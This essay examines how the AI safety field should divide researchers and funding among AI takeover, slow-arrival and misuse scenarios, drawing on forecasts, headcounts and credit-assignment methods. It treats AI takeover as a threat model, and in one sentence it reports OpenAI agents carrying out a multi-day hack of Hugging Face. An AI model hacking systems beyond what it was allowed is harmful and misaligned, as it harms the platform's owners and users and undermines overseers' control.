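A community that discovers an important new problem can send many people to work on it, so information is worth more to a community than to a person acting alone. As a very rough rule, 80,000 Hours suggested that a community should spend 5 to 30 percent of its resources on gaining information, through research or by trying new approaches. For 3,000 dedicated people, that would be 150 to 900. 80,000 Hours guessed that the real number was lower, with almost everyone in a few top areas or in areas that others had already explored.

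The 100-researcher example supports the lower end of that range. Suppose again that takeover's leverage is equally likely to be 2 or 8, but that the field can find out which before anyone commits. It would choose 26/41/33 if the leverage was 2 and 85/8/7 if it was 8. The average value rises from 12.05 to 12.59, so the field could use up to eight people to find the answer and still gain overall. Eight is a high estimate because it assumes that those people always succeed and that everyone else acts on what they find, and the information is worth nothing if nobody can move afterward.

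Expertise takes years to build, which is a reason to start early in several areas. 80,000 Hours found that policy specialists who deeply share the community's outlook are hard to find, and that newcomers can take several years to become trusted and fully informed. A field that already had a few misuse experts could expand quickly if misuse turned out to matter more than expected. But specialists are slow to change subjects, so a field of specialists can make less use of new information. These considerations favor a small permanent group in each plausible scenario, along with generalists who can join whichever group needs them.

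Disagreement widens the spread partly because people act on their own views, and partly because they can gain by compromising. 80,000 Hours imagines a person who values one option at 10 and another at 11, while the rest of the community values them at 30 and 10. It suggests that she take the first. The others' opinion is evidence that she has underrated it, and even if she hasn't, she gives up only one unit by her own standards and earns goodwill from people who gain twenty by theirs. For the same reason, a researcher who slightly prefers to work on AI takeover could work on misuse if others value that work much more.

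If opposing camps don't compromise, they can leave a third scenario short of people. Suppose half the researchers give takeover a weight of 1.0 and the slow world 0.5, and the other half reverse those numbers. Everyone gives misuse 0.45, and each camp thinks misuse should have 14 people. If each person works where she thinks she adds most, about 45 people end up on takeover, 45 on the slow world and only 9 on misuse, because each camp is compensating for what it sees as the other's mistake. If they averaged their weights first, misuse would get 15. The loss is small, less than 1 percent by the averaged weights, but it falls entirely on misuse, the one scenario both camps weight the same.

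Reputation is another reason to spread people out. 80,000 Hours thinks that tangible successes in widely respected areas help a community's standing, and its 10 percent for areas likely to succeed could help in this way. Work on one scenario can also damage work on the others. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of people who announce that AI is definitely coming in five years. If it takes 25, many people will say 15 years after the announcement that they have heard that before, and stop listening. The formula treats each scenario's results as separate, so it leaves out this damage. A field that concentrates on early AI can limit the damage by being careful about what it predicts in public, without moving anyone to other work.

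### Ord's broad timelines

The most developed recent argument for covering scenarios where transformative AI arrives late is Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026. Ord argues that well-informed people disagree so much about when AI will become transformative that nobody should plan around a single date. His median is 2038, but his 80 percent range is 3 to 100 years away.

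He points out that even people known for short timelines have wide distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gives a 28 percent chance that AI will become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current American presidential term, 35 percent for the next term, 13 percent for the one after and 24 percent for some later time. Planning only for the next term because it is the most likely would leave people unprepared for an earlier arrival and would waste the opportunities of a later one.

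Ord still favors hedging toward early arrival by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because society is least prepared for it. He wants governments, civil society and academics to do much more of this hedging, but worries that the specialists who already work on AI risk may overdo it.

How much a field should hedge depends on leverage and returns as well as on arrival dates. Kokotajlo's forecast puts a 37 percent probability on arrival after January 2033. Suppose a field assigns only a tenth of its people to that later period and the rest to the earlier one. With logarithmic returns, this is the best allocation only if early arrival offers 5.3 times as much leverage as late arrival. With square-root returns, 1.8 times is enough, so a split that seems reckless under logarithmic returns may be sensible under square-root returns.

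Ord also thinks that people who take late arrival seriously should be less attached to plans that depend on the details of today's world and spend less time following daily AI news. They should also be less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments, since others may be in charge by then.

### Does work on short timelines help in slow worlds?

Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher whose estimates Levin used, accepts in a comment on Ord's essay that plans should allow for a wide range of dates. But he thinks most people in the field, or at least most of its skilled labor, should focus on short timelines. He estimates about a 25 percent chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50 percent chance within five. He also thinks early scenarios offer more leverage, partly because people reason more practically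 about near-term events.

He adds that work aimed at short timelines should transfer fairly well to longer ones, while work aimed at long timelines seems to transfer less well to shorter ones. If he is right, takeover researchers already do some of the work needed in the slow world. If each of them contributes a tenth as much there as a dedicated person would, the best allocation with square-root returns changes from 69/17/14 to 79/8/13. If the fraction is 17 percent or more, the slow world needs no dedicated people, because 88 takeover researchers already do the work of 15 people there.

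That is a low bar, so the objection is serious. Its weakness is that the calculation treats transferred work as a full substitute for dedicated work. Some work may transfer that well, such as methods for testing whether a model is deceiving its users, if later models resemble today's. They may not, since large language models didn't exist nine years before Ord wrote his essay. Work tailored to current companies and officials would lose value even sooner. Its fit with present conditions is one of the arguments for focusing on short timelines, but projects that gain more from that fit are likely to transfer less.

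Greenblatt gives no examples of transfer in either direction, and he cautions that people who focus on short timelines should still consider the harm their work could do if AI arrives late. He is most sympathetic to a counterargument unrelated to transfer, that much of the field should work on improving the future after humanity has avoided takeover, and that this work has more leverage on longer timelines. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but says he is very uncertain.

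### When a field is too small to divide

Concentration also makes sense if work on a scenario takes many people to set up. Suppose the first five people on each scenario spend all their time recruiting, raising money and training others, so that n people produce w × √(n − 5). A field of fewer than 30 people should then work only on takeover. Between 30 and 46 people, it should add the slow world, and above 46 it should cover all three scenarios. If setup takes 20 people instead of five, even a field of 100 should work only on takeover, which would produce 8.94 units, compared with 8.66 from the best split between two scenarios.

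A minimum group size alone does less to justify concentration. If work on a scenario achieves nothing with fewer than five people, but all five count in full once they are there, even a field of ten should split into five on takeover and five on the slow world. That produces 3.35 units, compared with 3.16 if all ten work on takeover. The case for concentration depends mainly on how much effort a new group uses up before it becomes productive.

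With increasing returns, where a is greater than 1 and each new person adds more than the last, the whole field should work on takeover, no matter how large the field is. Returns could increase in a small research program where every new specialist makes the others more productive, but they are unlikely to keep increasing indefinitely.

Teams working on different scenarios can also share many of the benefits of size. 80,000 Hours lists legal advice, offices and fundraising among the costs that people can split by working together, and a misuse team can use the same lawyer and office as a takeover team. A job board or conference that makes 1,000 people 1 percent more effective adds the equivalent of ten people, whichever scenarios the 1,000 work on. These benefits are a reason to build a large, well-connected community, but not to concentrate it on one scenario. The case for concentration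 is stronger when teams can't share a resource, such as senior researchers who can supervise only one subject.

### Leaving the slow world to later people

Forethought points out that longer timelines let a field's resources grow. Some of that growth could come from people who don't yet work on AI risk. Suppose these newcomers will eventually do as much for the slow world as ten of the field's 100 researchers could. With square-root returns, the field should then put 9 of its own people there instead of 17. If the newcomers will do as much as 21 researchers could, the field should put none of its own people there.

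But the field can't be sure that outsiders will help. Ord addressed this problem in a comment on a related proposal that AI strategy researchers should postpone questions which people with better AI tools could answer later. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that others will do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50 percent chance that they will do none. Work on it today is then worth about half what it would be if no help were coming. With logarithmic returns, the question should get half as much work as an equally important one that nobody else will take up. If the chance of help is 90 percent, it should get a tenth as much.

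Ord concludes that the prospect of later help from AI should influence what people work on but shouldn't rule anything out, since a person's best project in one category is often more than twice as good as her best in another. He also doubts that anyone can be more than 90 percent confident of getting that help, except on a few questions. For example, AI might become good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy, or people might need an answer sooner than they expected.

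But his conclusion depends on logarithmic returns. With square-root returns, halving a scenario's weight cuts its headcount relative to the others to a quarter. If the slow world has a 50 percent chance of receiving ample help, the best allocation of the 100 researchers becomes 79/5/16.

People who join the field later also can't go back and start slow projects earlier. Ord estimates that a book, one of his examples, takes about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. Greenblatt's 50 percent chance of automated AI research within five years would cut the value roughly in half, if that milestone makes the book useless. To match the best short project, a five-year project therefore needs to be 1.25 times as valuable before this discount on Ord's figures,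 or twice as valuable on Greenblatt's. It needs to be more valuable still if work done now also benefits from being neglected, as Ord accepts.

Wiblin reports Ord's view that a loss of 20 or even 50 percent hardly matters if a long project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. Ord's best example is Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate more. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord credits them with thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

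But this project succeeded, and it had 17 years to grow. Someone deciding whether to found an organization today also has to account for the likelihood that it will fail. If the organization has a one in fifty chance of being 100 times as valuable as her best short project, and otherwise achieves nothing, it is only twice as valuable on average, which is just enough to break even on Greenblatt's figures. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain the best about half the time after she takes AI timelines into account.

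His answer therefore supports some early work on slow worlds, but not devoting a large share of the field to it. Suppose half of the slow world's weight comes from work that has to start now and that takeover researchers can't do. For the other half, each takeover researcher contributes half as much as a dedicated person would. With square-root returns, the best allocation is 84/4/12. Those four places should go to people with an unusual opportunity to build something over a decade. Ord would want people who can already achieve something on short timelines to continue that work.

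## Are slow and misuse-dominated worlds short of people?

The complaint that slow and misuse-dominated worlds are short of people combines three claims: these worlds are probable, few people in the AI safety community work on them, and few people elsewhere do. Each claim needs its own evidence. A slow world could be likely and still have enough people preparing for it, and the community could reasonably leave a danger alone if governments and companies were already dealing with it.

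### How likely is a late or gradual arrival?

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive still differ by decades, partly because they use different definitions. The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports answers given in April and May by a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters'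 median year was 2047.

Those years leave out the 20 percent chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. Including it gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. These figures are approximate because they treat the panel's medians as one person's forecast.

In July 2026, the central estimate on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. That question uses a different test, which requires a single system to pass a long adversarial Turing test and assemble a model car, among other tasks.

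The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone called the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project shortened its timelines slightly in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). But the forecast Ord cites from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its researchers, leaves a 37 percent chance that AI matching top experts will arrive after January 2033.

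Individual forecasts can also reverse direction within a year. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Someone in the middle of a five-year project can't change plans each time forecasts shift.

The panel's dates may be too late. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the research organization METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. On the AGI question, respondents also predict what the panel will agree on, which is not quite the same as predicting when AGI will exist. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* notes that the institute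 revised an earlier report after critics objected to its treatment of a similarly framed question. But someone who used Kokotajlo's forecast instead of the panel's would still have good reason to prepare for a late arrival.

A late arrival need not be gradual. AI progress could stall for 20 years and then accelerate sharply once AI automates its own research, or automation could begin in 2028 and change the world slowly. METR surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters for the pilot in *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), and describes significant disagreement about whether automated AI research would speed up progress dramatically. The arrival dates therefore support the "late" half of the slow world's definition much better than the "gradual" half.

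Some indirect evidence supports a gradual transition. On average, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of agriculture or the rise of humans. That is well above the roughly 20 percent for AGI by 2039, so some experts seem to expect AI to transform society before it meets the panel's demanding definition of AGI.

A likely scenario can still account for only a small part of the total risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent, and of a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent. The median expert attributes about 67 percent of all catastrophic risk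 to AI in that case, but only about 30 percent if progress is slow. If the total risk were also 15 percent with slow progress, AI would account for 4.5 percentage points of it, and slow progress would have to be more than twice as likely as rapid progress to contribute as much AI risk.

### How much of the danger comes from misuse?

Most estimates of misuse risk don't measure its share of catastrophic AI risk. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes an MIT study in which experts judged 24 AI risks for 2025 to 2030. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and organizations stay on their current course. Dangerous AI capabilities scored 21.5 percent, but that category combines weapons development and cyberattacks with deception and misalignment. Another leading category also covers cyberattacks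 and weapons.

The study also counts a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. A severe cyberattack could cause a loss that large without threatening humanity's future, so the study's percentages aren't comparable with estimates of extinction or takeover.

There is a more specific estimate for biology. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters thought recent AI capabilities could raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic by two to five times. This estimate is a good reason to take misuse seriously, but it doesn't cover how often such an epidemic would become a global catastrophe, or how that risk compares with the risk of takeover.

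Surveys of what people worry about are even less useful for this purpose. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, 11 percent of AI researchers named malicious use as their greatest concern, 10 percent named misuse, and 3 percent named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence. But someone worried about malicious use may be thinking of fraud or fake videos. A researcher could also consider AI takeover the worst possible outcome but still worry more about fraud because it is already happening.

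### What headcounts can show

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed count of the field. He estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimate for 2022 was 400. He used web searches and an AI research tool to find organizations, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

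Two versions of his list differ slightly, and one includes the training organization Apart Research twice. McAleese's other version has 604 technical staff at active organizations. He grouped them by research method, so any division by scenario requires some guesswork:

| Category | Staff | Scenario the work mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | Unclear |
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | 122 | Mostly takeover |
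| Evaluations of models | 100 | Takeover and misuse |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | Takeover and misuse |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | Mostly takeover |
| AI security | 21 | Mostly misuse |
| Eleven smaller categories | 60 | Mostly takeover |

On this sorting, about 35 percent of the staff work mainly on takeover and under 4 percent mainly on misuse. The other 62 percent are in categories that could apply to either scenario. McAleese told a reader who asked about misuse that most of the technical staff work on topics such as language model alignment, robustness and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules), which are relevant to both misalignment and misuse. The number working on misuse could therefore be anywhere from 21 to 393.

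The UK's AI Security Institute shows why the range is so wide. It provides half of the 100 evaluation staff, and it funds tests of whether models have dangerous knowledge about weapons and whether they can copy themselves. The best allocation in the 100-researcher example put 14 people on misuse, which would be about 85 of the 604. The field would reach that number if people in the mixed categories spent about a sixth of their time on misuse. The example's weights are invented, so 85 isn't a target, but any comparison like this depends heavily on how those people divide their time, which McAleese didn't measure.

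The non-technical list has 223 people in governance, 161 in research and 79 in advocacy, and those labels don't correspond to scenarios either. Neither list has a category for late or gradual arrival. Forethought gave building an AI safety community in China as an example of work whose benefits come slowly. McAleese lists only a few Chinese groups, but a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI commented that many are missing. He also thought his center had 18 people, not the 10 McAleese counted. A commenter from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant topics.

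Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) comes closer to counting people by the danger they study. It excludes misuse, policy and resilience, but it includes several research programs that help prevent misuse. Arb estimates that more than 100 people work on safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, and that 10 to 50 work on each of three other programs: testing models for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, removing dangerous knowledge from trained models, and filtering it out of training data. The estimates total at least 130 people.

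Arb estimates that between 111 and 290 people work on six kinds of tests that are mainly about misaligned AI, including tests for deception and self-replication. One person may be counted in several of these totals, and removing dangerous knowledge can also help against misaligned AI. The totals are too rough to show that the field is balanced, but they make it unlikely that almost nobody in technical AI safety works on misuse.

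Arb's estimates also show how much the size of the field depends on its definition. The review puts more than 500 people, "in some sense", on adjusting the behavior of current models through training, almost as many as in McAleese's whole technical field. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* pointed out that a section on the company AE Studio listed papers with apparently invented titles.

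Data from training programs show little about how people are distributed across scenarios. MATS, a well-known research fellowship, reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that MATS is prestigious and may place more of its participants than other programs do. Neither source groups fellows by scenario. Almost all entry programs target researchers, which may leave the field short of managers and advocates, but that imbalance between roles could exist even if every scenario had the right number of people.

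A 2024 series by the research organization FAR AI, based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, gives some idea of what people in the field believed before its recent growth. Many saw takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, though the interviewer found more disagreement than he had expected. Seventeen people are too few to show how the whole field was divided, and beliefs about the main threat don't reveal what people work on.

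### Where the money goes

Grants are easier to count than people, and they show that work related to misuse is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and have passed $150 million so far in 2026. In both 2024 and 2025, biosecurity received about 18 percent as much as the AI work.

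Biosecurity grants are a doubtful measure of preparation for misuse, because the same grant could also count as preparation for AI takeover. A call for biosecurity proposals from Coefficient Giving (2026) mentions both the danger that AI could help bad actors obtain novel biological weapons and a danger from increasingly capable AI systems themselves. Better air filtration, for example, protects people from an engineered virus whether a person or an AI releases it.

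Coefficient Giving started a team in 2025 to plan for transformative AI within the next few years. Its other AI teams are organized by theme and hedge across timelines. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI arrives late. That fits Greenblatt's view that much of the work would still be useful on longer timelines, though it may also reflect a funder's optimism about its own grants. The published totals don't show how much money goes to work useful only on long timelines.

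Other funders have become more interested in misuse. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives rough funding estimates for 11 of them, many based on public statements. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, includes biosecurity and cybersecurity in its work on AI resilience. It made no AI safety grants in 2025 but may give $250 million in 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, lists preventing misuse as one of its three AI safety priorities. It gave an estimated $30 million in 2025 and plans to give $100 million in 2026.

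Together, these two funders account for about a fifth of the roughly $1.8 billion that the listed funders expect to give in 2026. In 2025, their share was about a twentieth. Both also support work unrelated to misuse, so less than a fifth of the money will reach misuse work through them. But this calculation leaves out what Coefficient Giving and the other listed funders spend on misuse.

### Who works on misuse outside the community?

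Concern about misuse is common outside AI safety. In IST's *AI and the future of national security* (2026), a U.S. survey conducted between April and July, 72 percent of respondents ranked adversarial misuse among the top three threats to national security. But officials can rank a threat highly without assigning many people to it.

AI developers do much of the visible work on misuse. Most of the big developers fund safeguards, according to Arb Research. Google DeepMind's mitigation work includes banning accounts, training models to refuse requests and making them harder to jailbreak. Anthropic has a safeguards team and a separate team that tests for dangerous capabilities. xAI's safety teams focus, at least nominally, on misuse. Arb estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 percent of the staff at each of five leading companies, but it doesn't say how many people on those teams work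 on misuse.

Governments are harder to separate from the community because McAleese already counts some of their staff. His lists include 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American center that succeeded the U.S. AI Safety Institute. These 135 people are about 12 percent of his total of 1,100. Counting them as outsiders would make the community look smaller and the help from outside look larger.

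The cybersecurity industry is far larger than the AI safety field, but most of its staff protect customers from theft, fraud and interrupted service, so its total headcount would be a misleading measure of preparation for catastrophe. Some of that work also reduces catastrophic risk. For example, a power company that secures its network against criminals also makes a larger attack harder. The same work can also help against misaligned AI. In 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ordinary security measures are one defense against such attacks.

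Other work is easier to classify. A filter that stops a model from helping someone design a pathogen addresses catastrophe directly, while banning an account used for shopping scams does not. A count of company staff who work on "misuse" would include people doing either kind of work.

Developers' safeguards protect only models that the developer still controls. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it without the company's filters. Arb observes that Chinese AI companies often publish weights as soon as they finish training and often make little attempt at safety. Its review lists five research outputs on making open models resistant to misuse, compared with 57 on attacking current models to find their weaknesses. The lists aren't complete, but they suggest that outside research is thinner where companies can't monitor their users.

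Misuse by the people who control an AI system gets even less attention. A company has a commercial reason to stop customers from making weapons, but much less reason to restrict its own leaders. In McAleese's lists, the organizations whose subjects come closest are Forethought (8 people), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (5), Formation Research (2), and AI Lab Watch (1). Together they have 16 people, about 1.5 percent of the field. Staff at larger governance organizations probably work on the problem too. But Taylor's own estimates for Forethought give this danger a 20 to 25 percent chance if humanity avoids takeover, and even several times 16 people would be a small group for a risk of that size.

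Some outsiders are also useful in a slow world, even if they never think about timelines. A regulatory agency created today will probably still exist in 2035, and more people may join the field by then. McAleese found more than 300 researchers on Google Scholar who list AI governance as an interest, up from 45 in 2022. Many of them may study privacy or discrimination, so the increase is evidence that expertise is growing but not that more people are preparing for catastrophe.

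### What would show that a scenario is crowded?

We can't tell from headcounts alone whether work on takeover is crowded, because that depends on how much one more person would add in each scenario. Funders have some of the evidence. They could compare the best proposals they rejected in each area, or ask which organizations would accomplish most with one more employee. Coefficient Giving says it turns down good proposals and sees more promising projects than people to do them, but it doesn't publish a comparison between scenarios.

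Without such a comparison, any judgment of the present allocation depends on an assumption about returns. Coefficient Giving spent 5.4 times as much on its AI work as on biosecurity in 2025. Ignoring money from elsewhere, that ratio is optimal under square-root returns if the AI work has about 2.3 times the weight of biosecurity. Under logarithmic returns, it would need 5.4 times the weight. A critic who gives the AI work three times the weight would therefore want more money for it under square-root returns and less under logarithmic returns.

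The answer also depends on how much work people outside the field do. In the 100-researcher example, the field should put nobody on misuse if outsiders already do as much useful work on it as about 16 of its own researchers could. That is a fairly small amount for companies and governments to provide, but their work has to address the same danger. People who prevent online fraud, however many there are, would not replace someone who knows how to stop a company's leaders from using AI to seize power.

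The claim of neglect is therefore weakest for misuse by customers and criminals, which developers, governments and a growing number of funders already work to prevent. It is more convincing for openly published models and for misuse by those who control AI, although the evidence that one more person would add more in those areas is still indirect. For slow worlds, the forecasts give strong reason to prepare for late arrival, but the available counts can't show whether too few people are doing so. A survey asking people which arrival date and which danger their current project assumes would be more informative than another list of organizations.

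## How can people coordinate when nobody assigns the work?

Nobody in AI safety can order a researcher to work on a different scenario, so the field's allocation results from many separate decisions. Nadia, a hypothetical biosecurity specialist, has job offers from an organization that works on preventing AI takeover and a group that tries to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. She shares the beliefs of the 100 researchers in the earlier example, so she gives takeover a weight of 1.0 and misuse a weight of 0.45. If she considered only these weights, she would choose the job on preventing takeover.

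### One specialist and two job offers

Suppose 60 researchers already work on takeover, 20 on the slow world and 15 on misuse. With square-root returns, one more average researcher would add 0.064 on takeover and 0.057 on misuse, so takeover is still ahead, but only by 12 percent.

But Nadia would do 0.8 times as much as a typical takeover researcher and twice as much as a typical misuse researcher. Her work would therefore add 0.051 on takeover and 0.114, more than twice as much, on misuse.

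But both employers have another candidate. If Nadia turns down the takeover job, it goes to Lena, who would add 0.032. If she turns down the misuse job, it goes to Paul, another biosecurity specialist, who would add 0.103. Nadia would add 0.019 more than Lena but only 0.011 more than Paul, so the takeover job is again the better choice.

The last thing to consider is what Lena and Paul would do if Nadia took the job they wanted. Lena would go back to ordinary software work. Paul would join a new project on safeguards for openly published models, where he would add 0.040. The table shows the whole calculation in thousandths of a unit:

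| What Nadia has considered so far | Takeover job | Misuse job |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario weight | 1,000 | 450 |
| How many people already work there | 64 | 57 |
| Her own fit | 51 | 114 |
| Who would take the job otherwise | 19 | 11 |
| What that person would do instead | 19 | 51 |

The totals for all three people confirm the last row. Together they add 186 with Nadia on misuse, Lena on takeover and Paul on the new project, compared with 154 when Nadia works on takeover, Paul works on misuse and Lena is out of the field.

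The answer depends on what Paul would do after losing the job. If he would leave the field, the total with Nadia on misuse falls to 146, and she should choose takeover. If he is more than about 20 percent likely to join the new project, she should take the misuse job. So Nadia only has to estimate what one or two people would probably do, not how responsive the whole community is.

Single-player reasoning is good enough in some cases. If Lena and Paul would both leave the field after a rejection, Nadia can ignore what they do next and compare 19 with 11. If neither employer has another suitable candidate, the job she declines stays empty, and she can compare 51 with 114. She can also reason this way when the other people have already signed contracts, because her choice can no longer affect theirs. But the takeover job is better if her rivals would leave, and the misuse job is better if she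 has no rivals, so she still has to know something about the other candidates.

Nadia has been applying the rule for valuing a job that 80,000 Hours proposes. For Amy, who takes an opportunity that Bob might have taken, it is:

Amy's impact equals the value of the opportunity, minus the part of that value that would have happened anyway, plus the value of what Bob does instead.

People often forget the addition. They turn down a job because somebody else would do it, without asking what that person would do otherwise. 80,000 Hours leaves out the addition when it evaluates its own work, to be conservative. The two corrections partly cancel, because the more likely Bob was to take the opportunity, the more likely Amy is to free him for other work. Her impact is usually still less than the full value of the opportunity, since Bob's next-best option is probably worse and he may not share all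 her aims.

### Who gets the credit?

Nadia can choose without working out how much credit she deserves. Funders have a harder time, because they have to decide which organizations are worth funding, and several may claim the same result.

80,000 Hours illustrates the problem with GiveWell, which researches charities, and The Life You Can Save, which promotes them. In the example, the research and the promotion together bring in $10 of donations, and neither would bring in anything alone. Each group can truthfully say that the $10 depends on it, so each seems worth funding at $6. But donors who fund both spend $12 to raise $10. An AI safety fellowship and a university group could make the same claim about one new researcher.

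The simplest protection is to treat the groups as one organization and compare their joint cost with their joint result. But this is wrong if GiveWell has already done its research and would have done it anyway. A donor should then be willing to pay up to $10 for the promotion, because the money for the research has already been spent. The simple calculation can also give too little credit. If each group would have done the promotion had the other not done it, neither gets any credit, even though somebody had to do the work.

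Once donors know the joint result, they still have to divide it. Splitting by bargaining power favors groups that already have money, and splitting by cost rewards waste. Another option is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory. Each participant's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order in which the participants could join one at a time.

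For example, a policy specialist would achieve 4 units alone, an engineer would achieve 2 alone, and together they would achieve 10. If the specialist joins first, she adds 4 and the engineer adds 6. If the engineer joins first, he adds 2 and she adds 8. Her Shapley value is the average of 4 and 8, which is 6, and his is the average of 6 and 2, which is 4. With two people, each person's Shapley value is always what they could achieve alone plus half the gain from cooperating. The two values add up to the total of 10. If each person instead claimed everything that would be lost without them, she would claim 8 and he would claim 6, for a total of 14.

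The two charities have Shapley values of $5 each. Since each charity costs $6, a donor who used Shapley values would correctly refuse to fund the pair.

Nuño Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that people should also use Shapley values to decide what to do. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can fund either a joint project worth 15 units, which needs all of the money, or two separate projects worth 10 units each. If both back the joint project, 15 units depend on each person's donation, which looks better than the 10 from a separate project. But the joint project produces only 15 units in total, while the two separate projects produce 20. Each person's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so choosing the higher Shapley value leads them to the better option.

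The main objection to Shapley values is that other people's decisions may already be final. If Bob has paid his $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back, Alice adds 15 units by joining him and 10 by going elsewhere. If she compared her Shapley value of 7.5 with 10, she would go elsewhere and do less good. Defenders of Shapley values answer that Alice is now the only one still choosing, so her Shapley value is 15. That is correct, but it means the method gives the same answer as ordinary counterfactual reasoning in the case that prompted the objection.

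*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) rejects dividing credit altogether, following an argument that the philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984. In one example, two people together save two lives. Neither would have saved anyone alone, and each would have acted whatever the other did. On Parfit's view, each should count two lives rather than one when judging their own action, because both lives would have been lost without it.

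*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* takes the opposite view. It concerns work with outside groups that share a community's general goals but not its priorities, and it calls Shapley values the "indisputably correct" approach to cooperation. This view has some merit for a large funder, because outside groups will adjust next year's budgets to what the funder does this year, and their decisions are never quite final.

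But Shapley values can mislead people even when every decision is still open. Sempere offers an informal proof that people who each maximize their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good, but the square-root formula provides a counterexample. Suppose 65 researchers choose between takeover, with a weight of 1.0, and another project to which each person adds 0.1, however many join. If all 65 work on takeover, they produce 8.06, and each has a Shapley value of 0.124. Nobody maximizing their Shapley value would leave to add 0.1 to the other project, even though the last person on takeover adds only 0.062. The best split has 25 people on takeover and 40 on the other project, which produces 9.0.

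In the follow-up *Shapley Values II*, Sempere (2020) accepts that the method has other flaws. One is that groups gain credit by splitting up. If The Life You Can Save divided itself into two teams and the donations depended on both, the teams' combined share of the $10 would be $6.67, up from $5. Another is that the method rewards people who do very little. Sempere imagines a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter phones Anna, who provides all the money and time. In another version, Pamela phones Anna, but then pays half the cost and does half the work. If the project would have failed without the phone call, Peter's share is as large as Pamela's.

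Shapley values are therefore more useful for dividing a reward after the work than for choosing a scenario. People who share a goal and can talk to each other can compare the totals directly, as in Nadia's case, so they don't need Shapley values to choose. 80,000 Hours hasn't settled on a formula even for dividing rewards, and for now it recommends judging how important each contribution was.

### What employers, surveys and headcounts can reveal

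Nadia could get most of her numbers from the two employers. 80,000 Hours suggests asking hiring managers how much a candidate would achieve in the job, how much the next-best candidate would achieve, and what the other candidates would do if they weren't hired. A manager who finds this hard to express can name the yearly donation that the organization would value as much as hiring Nadia.

Managers already do some of this coordination. According to 80,000 Hours, they try not to hire people who would do far more good in another role. But each manager sees only one set of applicants. The takeover organization knows about Lena and the misuse group knows about Paul, so Nadia may be the only person who knows about both. Managers can also overestimate the importance of their own scenario, and comparing candidates for one job doesn't correct that.

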